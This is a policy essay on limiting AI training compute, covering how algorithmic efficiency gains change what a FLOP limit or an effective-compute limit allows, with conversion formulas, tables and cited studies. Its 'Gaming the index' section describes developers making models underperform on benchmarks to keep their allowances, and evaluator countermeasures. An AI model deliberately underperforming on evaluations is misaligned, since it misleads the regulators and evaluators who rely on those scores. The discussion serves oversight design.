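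Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, training compute explained 80–90% of performance. Methods shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5x in about 20 months, or roughly 3.5x a year. Below the frontier, the compute major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold over the same period.

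These results favour 3x to 6x for a limit on the largest runs. But the study relied mainly on one benchmark, and its data end with GPT-4.5. Epoch notes that capabilities have since improved without much growth in training compute. Its own best guess, which tries to include post-training, is 10x.

| Source | Efficiency gain a year | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x, later 1.5x–64x | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
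| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5x | not given | Methods shared across the field, 2022–2025 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 1x–50x | Models at the frontier of capability |
| Ho and colleagues | 9x | 3x–40x | Models with the most efficient methods |
| Epoch AI | 10x | 2x–50x | All training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16x–60x | 2x–200x around a guess of 20x | Catching up with earlier models |

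### Converting between the two limits

The conversion is a division:

permitted growth in FLOP = permitted growth in effective compute / efficiency gain

If negotiators apply the 2023 target of 1.58x a year to effective compute and efficiency improves 3x a year, the permitted factor for FLOP is 0.53x, so the largest run has to shrink by almost half every year. Starting from 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025, it would be down to 2e25 by mid-2030, about the compute used to train GPT-4. If efficiency improves 6x a year, it would be down to 6e23 by then, about twice the compute used to train GPT-3.

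A limit set at half the past trend is less severe, because efficiency gains raise the trend too. With training compute growing 5x a year and efficiency growing 3x, the effective trend is 15x a year. (*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a deliberately conservative 10x.) Half of 15x on a logarithmic scale is 3.9x, which allows FLOP to grow 1.3x. If efficiency improves 6x, the effective trend is 30x, half of it is 5.5x, and the permitted growth in FLOP is 0.9x. In general, a limit at half the trend lets FLOP grow by the square root of G/A, where G is the past growth in FLOP and A is the efficiency gain, so runs may grow only if compute has been growing faster than efficiency.

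The next table shows the reverse conversion, from a FLOP limit to the effective growth it allows. The percentages compare that growth, on a logarithmic scale, with the effective growth if FLOP grew 5x a year.

| Limit on FLOP | Effective growth at 3x efficiency | Share of the unrestricted pace | Effective growth at 6x efficiency | Share of the unrestricted pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x (runs stay the same size) | 3x | 41% | 6x | 53% |
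| 1.58x | 4.8x | 58% | 9.5x | 66% |
| 2.24x | 6.7x | 70% | 13x | 76% |

Halving FLOP growth therefore slows the growth of effective compute by only about a quarter to a third. Ho and colleagues reach a similar result on their capability index, which has risen about 0.55 units a year at the frontier. They expect it to rise about 0.3 units a year if training compute is held fixed.

This is a strong reason to count efficiency, but a FLOP limit has the great advantage that a developer can calculate the size of a run before it starts. Nobody can do that for effective compute, so regulators would have to estimate the efficiency gain, and their errors would compound. If they assumed 3x a year and the truth was 6x, the largest permitted run after five years would have 32 times the effective compute they intended.

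Shrinking runs also widen the hardware overhang and lower the limit towards run sizes that are easier to hide. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a fixed compute threshold has to fall as efficiency improves, and that developers could eventually train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible. Regulators also need to know the catch-up rate, because it determines how soon so little hardware would be enough.

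### The effective training footprint

In *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, Nardo tries to build algorithmic efficiency into the unit of measurement. A model's effective training footprint starts as the total FLOP used to train it from random initialization. A fine-tuned model inherits the footprint of the model it was built from, and a system made of several models has the sum of their footprints. If a major innovation cuts the FLOP needed for a given score by some factor, the footprint of every model trained with it is multiplied by that factor.

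The inheritance rule closes the loophole of training one model through several permitted runs. The multiplier is much harder to apply. Under Nardo's ceiling, the largest permitted footprint in January 2027 is 1e25. If efficiency has improved 3x a year since January 2022, a developer could use only 4e22 FLOP of actual compute, about a seventh of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Regulators would also have to decide which innovations are "major", although much of the gain may come from better data instead. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared models and datasets from different years and found that better data contributed more than better model designs.

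Nardo's list, which is explicitly incomplete, also doesn't cover distilled models. A developer could train a DistilBERT-style copy without inheriting the original's footprint.

### Correcting the limit with an index

One reader of Nardo's post suggested ignoring compute and limiting the yearly rise in average scores on a basket of leading benchmarks. A reply compared this to the way economists measure inflation and proposed a hybrid, in which the rule limits training compute directly and the basket adjusts the limit. As a formula:

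permitted run in year t = baseline × E^t / I

E is the permitted yearly growth in effective compute, and I is an efficiency index that starts at 1. If developers need half as much compute as they did at the start to get the same results, I is 2 and the permitted run is half as large as it would otherwise be. Regulators would only have to measure efficiency afterwards, not forecast it.

A basket of benchmarks needs regular updates, like the basket of products in a price index, because models reach the top score on most benchmarks within months or years. Ho and colleagues estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, so new benchmarks can replace old ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. They fitted the scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch's Capabilities Index uses the same method.

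To get I, regulators have to measure capability and also separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. The separation step produced the range of 1x to 50x.

The AI Futures Project's August proposal doesn't require an estimate of efficiency. It would adjust the compute minimums by something like Epoch's index, regardless of what made the index rise. The index would give more weight to risky abilities such as automating AI research. Regulators could adjust a limit on FLOP growth in the same way, but they would be correcting it only after models had improved.

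Either kind of adjustment could respond to noise. Ho and colleagues tested their index on simulated data and found that it could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. They recommend using it to prompt further investigation. A limit that moved automatically with each reading would often move in response to noise, so regulators would do better to use averages over a year or more.

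The index would also be hard to explain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that combining many benchmarks makes the resulting number harder to interpret. A government would have to justify cutting a company's allowance by pointing to a score that doesn't correspond to any particular task.

### Gaming the index

Developers currently benefit from high benchmark scores, and some tune their models to the benchmarks, which makes efficiency look better than it is. Under an indexed limit, a high score would reduce the next year's allowance, so developers would want their models to look inefficient. They could make models underperform on the benchmarks, publish results late or keep their best models for internal use.

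The reader who proposed the basket thought developers would have no reason to cheat, because journals could refuse papers whose gains exceeded the limit. This argument is unconvincing for companies that don't need journals. The reader also noted that developers might move into fields the basket doesn't cover, and suggested testing general language models in each new field first and letting specialised models improve only from that level.

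The AI Futures Project proposes stronger safeguards, including private benchmarks and letting outside evaluators test models that companies haven't released. To catch deliberate underperformance, evaluators could train a model further on the tested tasks and see whether hidden ability emerges. Automated auditors could also search the company's research records for signs that the company taught the model to do badly.

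### Efficiency gains that depend on compute

The conversion assumes that the limit does not affect how fast efficiency improves. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of recent years. Most innovations improved efficiency by less than 2x, and by the same factor at every size they tested. The large exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. They estimate that this switch and a better balance between data and parameters account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. They put total progress from 2012 to 2023 at 2.1x a year.

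If they are right, slower growth in compute also slows efficiency. As an illustration, suppose that efficiency has improved 3x a year while compute grew 5x, and that 88% of the improvement came from scale. Then:

efficiency gain = 1.14 × g^0.6

where g is the yearly growth in FLOP. An effective limit of 1.58x would allow runs to grow 1.2x a year instead of shrinking to 0.53x. If runs stopped growing, efficiency would improve only 1.14x a year.

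The finding also means that a rule has to name a reference method. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of successive Transformer models, measured against an LSTM, keeps growing by about 63% a year as runs get larger. The same models show no efficiency growth when measured against a standard Transformer, so a limit on effective compute would then be identical to a FLOP limit.

Their evidence is weaker at the frontier because they ran experiments below 1e18 FLOP and extrapolated to more than 1e22. Epoch also thinks better data is a stronger explanation for recent progress than scale. A limit on the largest run might speed up efficiency gains, since developers would have spare chips for experiments and more reason to run them. However, Epoch cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small tests but fail in large ones.

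Automating AI research could push the rate up much further. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI research could keep accelerating itself with fixed compute and staff. It does in 49% of his simulations, ranging from none of those in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress to 85% of those in the fastest fifth. His model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it may overstate the chance. Even so, a regulator who fixed the conversion at 3x or 6x could find it badly out of date within a year or two.

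### What happens to each anchor

The table shows what each anchor's factor allows in FLOP if the limit applies to effective compute and efficiency improves steadily.

| Anchor | Factor before conversion | FLOP growth at 3x efficiency | FLOP growth at 6x efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the past trend, with efficiency added to the trend | 2.24x | 1.3x | 0.9x |
| 2023 target | 1.58x | 0.53x | 0.26x |
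| Constant spending | 1.49x | 0.50x | 0.25x |
| Cap on the chip stock | 4x | 1.3x | 0.67x |
| Safety reviews, one 4x step every 18 months | 2.5x | 0.84x | 0.42x |
| 2e29 FLOP in mid-2035 | 1.8x | 0.61x | 0.30x |

The division suits some anchors better than others. Constant spending is meant to let developers keep whatever they gain without a larger budget, including gains from better methods, so its factor makes most sense in FLOP. Plan A's cap on chips comes with separate restrictions on software, and as long as those hold, efficiency barely improves and the factor stays near 4x. The division is necessary for safety reviews because the companies' original steps already counted effective compute.

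Algorithmic progress matters most when the limit is chosen to meet a target date. If 2e29 FLOP is dangerous with the methods of mid-2025 and efficiency improves 3x a year, the equivalent run in mid-2035 needs only about 3e24 FLOP, less than GPT-4 used. If negotiators chose a limit of 1.8x a year in raw FLOP to keep 2e29 FLOP out of reach until 2035, developers could train the equivalent of that run around the start of 2029. If efficiency improved 6x a year, they could do so a year earlier.
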